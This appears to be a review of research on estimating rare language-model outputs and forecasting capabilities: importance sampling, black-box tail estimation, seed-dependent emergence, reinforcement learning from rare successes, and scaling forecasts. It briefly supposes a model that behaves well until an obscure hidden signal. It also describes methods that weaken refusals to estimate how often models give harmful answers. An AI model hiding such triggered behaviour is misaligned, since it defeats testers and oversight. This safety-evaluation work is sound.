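Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on very small models of one, two and four layers. They always took the token with the highest score, so the only randomness came from the input. The inputs were random strings of eight types, including fragments of computer code and Spanish words. For each type and model, they chose 256 tokens that each scored highest for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion, in a count over 4.3 billion inputs. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only about 65,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would rarely produce the token.

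Both versions of importance sampling searched for inputs that raised the token's score. The better form of activation extrapolation split each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts, then paired each input's first part with every input's second part, as if the two were independent. This turned 65,000 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by this recombination method. Fitting a simple bell curve was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token.

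Wu and Hilton still want better methods of the kind that importance sampling outperformed, because importance sampling only works if its search finds an example, and some examples may be practically impossible to find. They illustrate this with a hash function, a program that scrambles any input into a number that looks random. No computer could find an input that produces a particular 256-bit number, so a search would fail and the estimate would be zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives the probability as $2^{-256}$. A model that behaves well until it receives some obscure signal might pose the same difficulty for testers who don't know the signal.

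Their other reason is that a developer who can estimate the probability of a bad output can train the model to reduce that estimate. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. An estimate that needs no example of the failure might let them train against failures that nobody has found. This is still only a hope because the experiments covered single tokens in tiny models, and a developer worried about a single token could filter it out.

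### Whether to prefer high or low errors

The ranking of these methods depends on how one scores their errors. Wu and Hilton used a measure that penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one ten times too high. It is also infinite for an estimate of zero, which the methods often gave. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise estimates that are too low.

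They also developed a method that works with activations. It starts from typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, creates variations of these, and repeats the process until some produce it. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage. On Wu and Hilton's test, when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method, which tends to overestimate, did better than the new one. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

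So a developer checking for a catastrophic failure might prefer the recombination method even though its estimates are less accurate. An estimate of zero is the most dangerous error in that situation, because it looks like evidence of safety when it may only mean that the search failed.

The test is also less exact for the rarest outputs. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its "true" probability has a standard error of nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu used the same models, with up to four layers, and it is unknown whether their results hold for modern models. Their method may also find activations that no real text could produce.

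### Whole answers from larger models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to full answers from five openly available models, the smallest with one billion parameters. They first showed how much a single answer per query can miss by giving each model 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and having another model judge whether the answers were harmful.

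| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always takes the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. Any checker of rare successes needs a very low false alarm rate. One false alarm in 10,000 answers would be enough to produce a hit on 63% of requests, so the judge's rate on Olmo-3-7B's answers must have been lower than that.

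Angell and colleagues altered each model to refuse less often, choosing the strength of the alteration to keep the errors in their estimates small. They then used importance sampling to match the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing any harmful answers. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and it saved the most samples when the behaviour was rarest.

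This check only covers probabilities down to about one in 10,000, because Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out the requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The method gives much lower estimates for some requests, including one of about $5\times10^{-12}$ for Phi-4, but no experiment shows whether these are right.

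Small changes in wording could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the rewording most likely to produce one. A precise estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words. To predict that, testers still have to study how risk varies between queries, as Jones and colleagues did.

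Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the task was much easier than a real forecast because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and both contained rewordings of the same requests.

### Blending two models

Pernice and Aranguri, in a post on the online forum LessWrong called *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, make use of models that lie between the original and the altered one. At every token they blend the scores of the two models,

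$$z_{\text{blend}} = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{altered}}$$

so $\alpha = 0$ gives the altered model and $\alpha = 1$ the original. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of $\alpha$ where it does so fairly often. They found that, below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises, so they extend that line to $\alpha = 1$.

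Suppose the blend complies 40% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$, 20% at 0.55, 10% at 0.6 and 5% at 0.65. The rate halves with every step of 0.05. Seven more steps lead to the original model, which should therefore comply about 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,560 tries. This estimate needs only a few hundred samples, while ordinary sampling would need about 7,700 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

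One test of the method used Qwen 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, and requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to distinguish the requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 100,000 samples from those that drew none. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it also beat importance sampling.

The 30-fold saving isn't directly comparable to the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues report, because it measures how well the method sorts requests into groups. A method could sort them perfectly and still estimate every probability ten times too high. The straight line has also been observed in only one small model, with no theory to explain it, and the estimate depends on the line continuing through the region where checking it is impractical.

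### Models that testers can only query

Most of these methods need access to a model's weights or at least its token probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present RareTrap, which uses only prompts and responses. They applied it to ten open models, including one with 30 billion parameters, and to two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They studied extremely long responses and, for the open models, endless repetition, both of which waste computing power.

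RareTrap estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. In one experiment, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a response of at least 20,000 tokens. They sent it 1,000 random prompts and found that a tenth of the responses were longer than about 880 tokens. They then made 900 variations on the prompts behind those responses and kept a variation only if its response was also that long. A tenth of the responses in the new group exceeded about 1,700 tokens. After another round, a tenth exceeded about 8,100 tokens, and in the final group about a third reached 20,000. The estimated probability of a response that long is therefore $0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335$, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and ordinary sampling with that many queries would have found only about one such response. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 queries.

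In four checks on open models, the average of five RareTrap estimates agreed with ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues don't claim the estimates are accurate for much rarer events. Many of the events they measured weren't rare. In 16 of the 40 experiments on open models, at least a tenth of the prompts caused the behaviour, and Phi-4-reasoning reached 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts.

These high rates are partly due to the prompts, which are 40-token strings that a mathematical procedure picks from another model's vocabulary. Few users would type anything like them, and the safety filter for Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Using a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour happens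 in real use.

The method also depends on knowing which responses came closest to the event. This is easy for length, since a response of 8,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than one of 800 is. It is much harder for a request that a model either refuses or answers in full, because refusals look much alike. The token probabilities that Jones and colleagues used can distinguish between refusals, but a tester who sees only the text needs another measure of how close each one came.

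## The chance that a training run produces the capability

The methods described so far estimate what an existing system can do. A developer planning a training run has no system to test, and needs to estimate the chance that the run will produce the capability. For some capabilities this chance is well between 0% and 100%, because the outcome depends on the random seed even when the developer has fixed the data, the model's size and the procedure.

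### Models that differ only in their seed

The seed determines a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training data. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell how much the seed matters. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on two simple tasks, counting from one number to another and adding long numbers. They used 250 seeds for each size of counting model and 200 for each size of addition model. The tests used longer sequences than any in training (60 steps versus at most 30 for counting, and 40 versus at most 35 for addition), so a model could pass only by learning a procedure that works at any length.

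At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that solved the longer problems and those that failed. For addition, the share of successful models grew gradually with size. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size, so anyone who had trained a single model of each size would probably have seen a sudden leap, which researchers call *emergence*.

The chance per training run can also be zero. Counting models with one layer failed the longer problems with every seed, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Highly successful models first appeared when the number of layers rose from two to three. As the counting models became wider, the share that succeeded first fell and then rose, even though the successful models kept improving.

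The pattern also appeared in tasks closer to ordinary language. In one, a model had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary ("does") to the front, and a simpler, wrong rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first ("doesn't"). The questions in the training data fitted both rules. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models for each set-up and tested them on sentences for which the two rules give different questions. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

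Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so to test general knowledge the researchers started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters (weights). They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 models scored close to zero because they didn't give answers in the required format. At 10%, one group still scored close to zero and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or more. A model three times as large reached that level in every run with the 10% mixture. This experiment is weaker evidence about full training runs, because the 80 models shared most of their starting weights and the groups differed mainly in whether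 they had learned to answer in the right format.

Zhao and colleagues also found separate groups when they measured how much probability the models gave to the right answers. They used this measure because it has no pass mark, and a strict pass mark can make small differences between models look large. The models' average error on training text varied smoothly around a single value, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen no sign of the two groups.

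### When the ability appears during training

The seed can also determine when a model learns something. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, which it had to supply.

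Some of the smaller models never learned to do this in 143,000 training steps. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart. Testing a half-trained model is therefore a poor way to predict what it will be able to do slightly later.

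These results come from one example of each task, and the researchers found that a model can learn different examples of the same task at different times. Some abilities were also less reliable than repetition. At around 124 million parameters, the models trained from most seeds often could not work out which of two people named in a sentence was receiving something.

### Searching for an attention pattern

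Baherwani and colleagues attribute the sudden jumps to *attention*, the mechanism through which a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes the current one. A model has many attention heads, and each gives a weight to every earlier token. To repeat a sequence, the model needs one head that puts its weight on the previous token and another that finds the matching place in the first copy. These patterns of weights are *sparse*, meaning that a head has to put nearly all its weight on a few tokens.

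To test this explanation, the researchers compared the last saved copy of a model that failed a task with the first copy that solved it. They ran the earlier copy on the same text, replaced the attention weights of one head with those from the later copy, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. After doing this for every head, they replaced the attention weights of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once. This procedure, called *patching*, closed most of the gap between the two copies. Patching fewer heads helped less. So the earlier copy already had most of what it needed to solve the task, and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. However, the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same example they were testing, so the result shows that these patterns are enough to produce the ability on that example, but not that the right attention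 patterns are all that a model lacks for every ability.

An artificial task shows why such a pattern can be hard to find. The model receives 16 bits and must predict whether the number of ones among three of them, which aren't identified, is odd or even. Finding two of the three doesn't improve its predictions, because the third still makes odd and even equally likely, so the model gets no signal that it is closer to the answer. When each output depended on eight bits instead of three, which raises the number of possible combinations from 560 to 12,870, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. Nudging the attention weights towards the right bits let it learn this harder version in fewer than 1,000.

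Models with more attention heads did better on this task. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so with more heads, it is more likely that one finds the pattern. If so, larger models succeed more often for much the same reason that a longer campaign is more likely to succeed.

### What a single training run can tell a forecaster

An average over seeds may not match any actual model's score, as in the earlier example of ten models from one recipe. The three-layer models in the question-forming experiment mostly scored around 70%, but seven models scoring 100% and three scoring 0% would have the same average. It is therefore better to forecast both the share of runs that succeed and how well the successful ones perform.

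One failed run is also weak evidence about the next. If a forecaster initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, they should still give a second run a one-in-three chance of success after the first fails. Ruling out a success rate of 5% or more at the usual 95% confidence level would take 59 failed runs in a row. Even a 5% chance can matter a great deal if many developers use similar methods. If 20 developers each train a model with an independent 5% chance of acquiring a dangerous ability, the chance that at least one model acquires it is 64%. That chance would be lower if the developers' data and methods were so similar that their models tended to succeed or fail together.

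How far these findings apply to the largest models is unknown, because developers seldom train them twice. The Pythia models in the study all had fewer than a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues call it an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Large models probably all learn to repeat a sequence, but an ability at the limit of what they can learn might depend on the seed, as repetition does in small models. Or large models may have so many attention heads and so much data that the seed hardly matters. Settling this would take dozens of full-scale training runs, and Zhao and colleagues worked with small and partly reset models because of the cost.

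### How reinforcement learning turns a rare success into a habit

In post-training, developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times. Each success scores 1 and each failure 0, and training adjusts the model according to each attempt's score minus the group's average. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, this difference is 15/16 for the success and −1/16 for each failure, so training strongly favours the tokens in the successful attempt and slightly discourages those in the others. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

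Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt and makes a million attempts in training. It will succeed about 100 times even if training has no effect. Nearly all of these successes will be in separate groups, so about 100 of the 62,500 groups will contain a success to reinforce. If reinforcing them raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, the next million attempts will contain about 1,000 successes, and learning will speed up. If the starting chance is instead 1 in 100 million, there is a 99% probability that a million attempts will contain no success to reinforce.

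In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how many successes a training run needs to produce a capability. They used a puzzle game in which the player has to open a locked chest. A key usually works but fails by chance one time in five. In a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer will open it, so after two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. They trained small models on games in which players seldom switched tools in time, then gave each model about 100,000 attempts of reinforcement learning on nine puzzles of this kind.

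Of 210 training runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine puzzles, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one win from switching, which the researchers could calculate before training. One run in ten learned to switch with about 10 such groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80. If the same figures held in the earlier example, a starting chance of 1 in 10,000 per attempt would give the training run a better than 90% chance of acquiring the habit, and 1 in 100,000 would give it about a 10% chance. But the largest model in these experiments had 85 million parameters, and the number of groups needed changed with the model's size and the training settings.

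Reinforcement learning can also make a rare ability rarer. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of every 232 relevant decisions in the original games, none of 90 runs learned it, and training removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability the models had given to switching. The key usually worked, so training kept rewarding its use. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then repeated the experiment at the 1-in-232 level with four and eight times as many attempts, and 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. Someone who saw only the first 90 runs might have concluded that reinforcement learning couldn't teach switching.

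A reinforced success may spread to other tasks. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the puzzles during training, but its probability of switching on that puzzle still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general habit of changing tools after a failure. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found much less spread between hard problems. On 60 problems that the model had solved at least occasionally, training raised the success rate from 10% to 28%, but the gain was confined to the problems on which it had succeeded. The habit of finishing an answer, which every problem requires, did carry over. So training might produce a dangerous ability without rewarding it directly, if the ability depends on a habit that training rewards on other tasks.

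### Tasks with no success at the start

Several experiments started from tasks that a model had never solved. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a map with ten branches of ten points each and asked for the path from the centre to a given end point. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, and so did three methods meant to help when successes are scarce. Two of those methods credit individual steps that make success more likely, but they could not identify such steps because no attempt ever succeeded. All four methods worked on a smaller map that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

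The model did learn the hard task when half the training problems were maps with five branches of five points. Maps that were too easy didn't help. With only two branches, the model learned to check two and stop, and with branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly. Prakash and Buvanesh also succeeded by including all the types of map at once, which avoided having to choose the right difficulty.

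Partial credit can serve the same purpose. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in an invented programming language, which Qwen3-4B failed to solve in 128 tries each. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't work, so the researchers first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. After this switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each step had 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced about 35 successes during the apparently flat period. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes similar jumps on individual hard problems, which often stay unsolved for many steps before the model abruptly starts solving them.

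Neither remedy always works. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also tried training on easier puzzles first. One family led to near mastery of the target puzzles, but another of similar difficulty did not. The helpful family, like the target puzzles, involved finding patterns in sequences, while the other involved treating sequences as numbers. Developers can also train a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a billion-parameter model initially stayed near zero on school mathematics with reinforcement learning alone, but improved faster if it had first trained on examples.

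### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as debated in October 2026. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case in 2025 that it only makes existing abilities more reliable. As Sun and colleagues summarise it, models trained with reinforcement learning do better when they get one try per problem, but the original models match or overtake them when both get many tries.

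*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the sceptics. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once. But its average success rate on a single try was already 23.5%, so the result is little evidence about abilities that start near zero.

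*AuXSpec* (2026) found evidence to the contrary. It tested a model on writing formal descriptions of what programs should do, with up to 256 tries per problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 33 problems that the original did not, and missed one that the original solved. However, 256 failures on a problem rule out only a chance of success above about 1.2%, and the original model was still catching up as the number of tries grew. The evidence from Sun and colleagues has a similar limitation. If the model failed 128 times on each of their 100 test puzzles, its average chance of success could still have been as high as 1 in 4,000.

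Part of the disagreement is therefore about where to draw the line between a very rare ability and an absent one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that training can build a new ability by improving the parts of a task that a model can already do. Suppose a task has five steps and the model manages each 1% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 10 billion tries, so no test of the original model would reveal the ability. If training on easier tasks raises each step to 95%, the model will complete the whole task 77% of the time. The combined ability is new for any practical purpose, even though training only made existing abilities more reliable.

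*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that algorithms of this kind can't make progress if the original model never produces a correct answer. This is reassuring about a dangerous task only if the developer trains on that task alone. If the training will also include easier tasks, partial credit or worked examples, a forecaster should test the original model on each step of the dangerous task as well. A model that always fails the whole task may already succeed at each step often enough for training to reinforce that step.

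## Forecasting a capability from models that barely have it

Before an expensive training run, a developer can test smaller models that it trained in the same way. If these already succeed 20 or 30% of the time, the developer can extend the trend to the larger model, but if they all score zero, the scores show no trend. Several methods are designed to find a trend in such cases, but they can work only if the ability is already growing in the smaller models, too slowly for an ordinary test to detect.

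### Whether capabilities appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that smaller language models lacked and larger ones had. They catalogued 137 such abilities, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Performance stayed close to random guessing until models reached some critical size and then rose well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the results of small models.

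Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time will score 0.1%. At 70% per token it scores 3%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Accuracy per token can improve steadily while the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a 0.1% success rate will usually score zero on it.

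This explains the shape of the curve, but anyone who needs the whole answer still has to predict when the score will rise.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict for another reason, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. Suppose it gives 40% to the right one of four options. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 20% each, but not if one of them gets the whole 60%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option as well as that of the right one.

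They studied five model families on twelve tests. For about 90% of the questions on one test, the probability that models gave to the right answer closely followed the computing power used to train them (a correlation above 0.75). The share of questions with such a high correlation fell to about 40% when they divided that probability by the total for all the listed options, and fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. A smoother score based on squared errors did not restore the correlation, so a finer measure is not enough if it still depends on the probabilities given to the wrong answers.

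Some jumps remain even in smooth measures. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found sudden rises on two multiple-choice tests after replacing accuracy with a measure based on probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites sharp changes in smooth measures, the error on single examples, and models' internal representations during a single training run. According to the review, which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model is still an open question. Differences between random seeds can also create an apparent jump if researchers train only one model of each size.

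So the choice of measure explains only some of the jumps. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are, and that nobody can yet tell whether new forecasting methods will help.

### Counting successes too rare for an ordinary test

The most direct way to look for a hidden trend is to take far more samples. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced a method called PassUntil, which draws answers to a problem until $r$ of them are right. If this takes $K$ draws, the estimated chance of success is

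$$p \approx \frac{r}{K}$$

They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and capped $K$ at a large number such as 100,000. With $r=2$ and a very small $p$, the estimate is on average about twice the true value, because a lucky early success raises it a lot. This error is small compared with the differences in success rates between model sizes, which can be a factor of hundreds.

Their forecast starts from the finding that a model's error on text falls in a regular way as the model grows. The probability of a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so $-\ln p$ is the sum of the model's errors on those tokens. If each error shrinks towards zero at the same rate as the number of parameters $N$ increases, then

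$$p = e^{-cN^{-a}}, \quad \text{so} \quad \ln(-\ln p) = \ln c - a\ln N$$

where $c$ reflects the difficulty of the task and $a$ the speed of improvement. The second form is a straight line, which a forecaster can fit to small models and extend to larger ones.

Suppose that $-\ln p$ halves each time a model becomes ten times larger, and that the smallest model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

| Parameters | $-\ln p$ | Success rate | Chance that 100 attempts all fail |
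|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 11.5 | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 5.8 | 0.3% | 73% |
| 10 billion | 2.9 | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 100 billion | 1.4 | 24% | practically zero |

A tester who made 100 attempts with each model would probably see no successes from the two smaller models, about six from the next and 24 from the largest. The ability would seem to appear somewhere between one and ten billion parameters. A tester who made a few hundred thousand attempts with the smallest model and a few thousand with the next would see the trend and could forecast the success rates of the two larger models.

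Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and other text. The small models had success rates of around one in 100,000. The researchers fitted curves to the success rates of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used the curves to forecast the success rate at 2.4 billion. They tried both a single curve for the whole test and a separate curve for each problem.

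| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from separate curves | Forecast from one curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (models trained on code) | 5.99% | 5.99% | 6.55% |
| Writing code (models trained on the mixture) | 4.28% | 4.40% | 5.19% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.346% | 0.352% | 0.377% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.261% | 0.311% | 0.238% |

The paper's headline result is its first forecast, which was off by only 0.05% of the true value. That was the best of eight forecasts, and the worst was off by 21%. Even the worst is a good forecast for a success rate that an ordinary test might record as zero. But the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and it still failed at least 94% of the time on every task. These experiments therefore don't show that the method can predict when a rare success will become routine.

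### Tasks on which progress speeds up

The straight line did not fit every task. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which a model must pick up a deliberately unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five, success rates rose further and further above the line, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples, and the researchers could not determine the shape of the curve.

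Hu and colleagues prove that improvement on a task with many steps slows down, rather than accelerating, if each step follows its own straight line. The easy steps soon stop mattering, so the hardest step determines how fast performance on the whole task improves.

They suggest instead that a model may have several internal ways of solving a task, and that its success depends on the best one. For example, a model might add numbers by recalling similar sums or by calculating the answer. Suppose recall improves as in the earlier table. Calculation starts out much worse, but its $-\ln p$ falls to a tenth with each tenfold increase in model size.

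| Parameters | Success by recall | Success by calculation | Success by the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.001% | $10^{-48}$% | 0.001% |
| 1 billion | 0.3% | 0.001% | 0.3% |
| 10 billion | 5.6% | 32% | 32% |
| 100 billion | 24% | 89% | 89% |

A forecaster who tested the two smaller models would see only recall improving and would predict 5.6% and 24% for the larger ones. More samples would make the forecast more precise but no more accurate, because calculation contributes almost nothing to the small models' results.

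The evidence for this explanation is that a curve that assumes two internal methods fits the results better than a straight line. But the curve has four adjustable parameters and the line has two, so the curve would tend to fit better even if the explanation were wrong. Hu and colleagues call their check superficial. They also fitted these curves after seeing all the results, so they have not shown that anyone could forecast an acceleration.

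### Training weaker models on the task

If weak models almost never succeed at a task, a developer can train them further on it, which is called *fine-tuning*, and see which ones begin to improve. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifts the point at which models begin to succeed toward weaker models, and that more training examples shift it further. They used this pattern to predict when models will succeed without fine-tuning, given only a few examples in the prompt.

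They measure a model's general strength by its average error on text, so a lower number means a stronger model. If $E$ is the error at which success starts to rise above chance and $D$ is the number of examples used in fine-tuning, their formula is

$$E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ come from fitting the curve to the results. The forecast is the value of $E$ when $D$ equals the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

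Suppose that models fine-tuned on 8,000 examples of a task begin to succeed at it once their error on text falls to 2.3. With 1,000 examples, the error must fall to 2.2, and with 125, it must fall to 2.1. Each eightfold cut in examples lowers the required error by 0.1. A model given about 16 examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning should therefore begin to succeed at an error of about 2.0, even if no such model exists yet.

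The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open model family. They fitted the formula to partly trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true point of emergence. The table shows how much more computing power went into training the first model with the capability than into training the strongest model needed for a successful forecast.

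| Test | Advance warning in computing power |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

These forecasts give little warning. Even the best of them would not have reached a developer's next model if it used ten times the computing power of the last. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has demonstrated forecasts across a thousandfold increase in computing power, but for abilities that smaller models already show. The method also predicts only when success begins to rise, not how high it will go.

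Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of difficult programming problems called APPS, of which the Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16%. From the effects of fine-tuning, they predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion. A model at the predicted point would have an error on text only about 0.15 lower than that model's, which suggests that a margin of 0.1 can represent a large difference in size.

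Fine-tuning can also reveal a more immediate risk. If a weak model can do something dangerous after training on a few hundred examples, anyone who can fine-tune it may already have access to that ability.

### Showing a model part of the solution

A developer can also make the task easier without changing the model. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving models hints. The hint is the first part of a worked solution, the whole solution with some of the words hidden, or a stronger model's token scores, which are added to those of the model under test. With enough help, even weak models succeed fairly often, and their success rates rise smoothly as the hints increase.

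The forecast comes from working out how much help is worth how much computing power. In its simplest form, the success rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)}}$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of the computing power used in training, $H$ is the amount of help and the $\beta$s are fitted numbers. The full version adds a minimum and a maximum success rate. After fitting the curve to the smaller models at every level of help, the forecaster sets $H$ to zero and $C$ to the value for the larger model.

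Suppose a model trained with $10^{20}$ calculations solves half the problems when given the first 75% of each solution. A model trained with $10^{21}$ needs the first 50% to do as well, and one trained with $10^{22}$ needs 25%. Each tenfold increase in training computation reduces the share needed by 25 percentage points, so a model trained with $10^{23}$ should solve half the problems without hints. This forecast doesn't depend on the smaller models' unaided scores, which might all be close to zero.

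Delphi is a family of models that differ mainly in size and amount of training. Those trained with less than $10^{22}$ calculations solved 0.5 to 2% of the problems in GSM8K, while the largest, trained with $10^{23}$, solved 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points by giving hints from a stronger model to models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. Fitting a curve to the same models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low.

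This accuracy depended on averaging results over several seeds for most model sizes. With only one seed per size, the mean error over all their Delphi forecasts of this kind rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

They also tested the approach on families of finished models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, using competition mathematics from 2025 and 2026 and a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam. Across all families and tests, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, a curve through the unaided scores of two small models predicted nearly 100% for a larger one that scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Hints also gave better forecasts than extra attempts at each problem, the kind of help PassUntil relies on.

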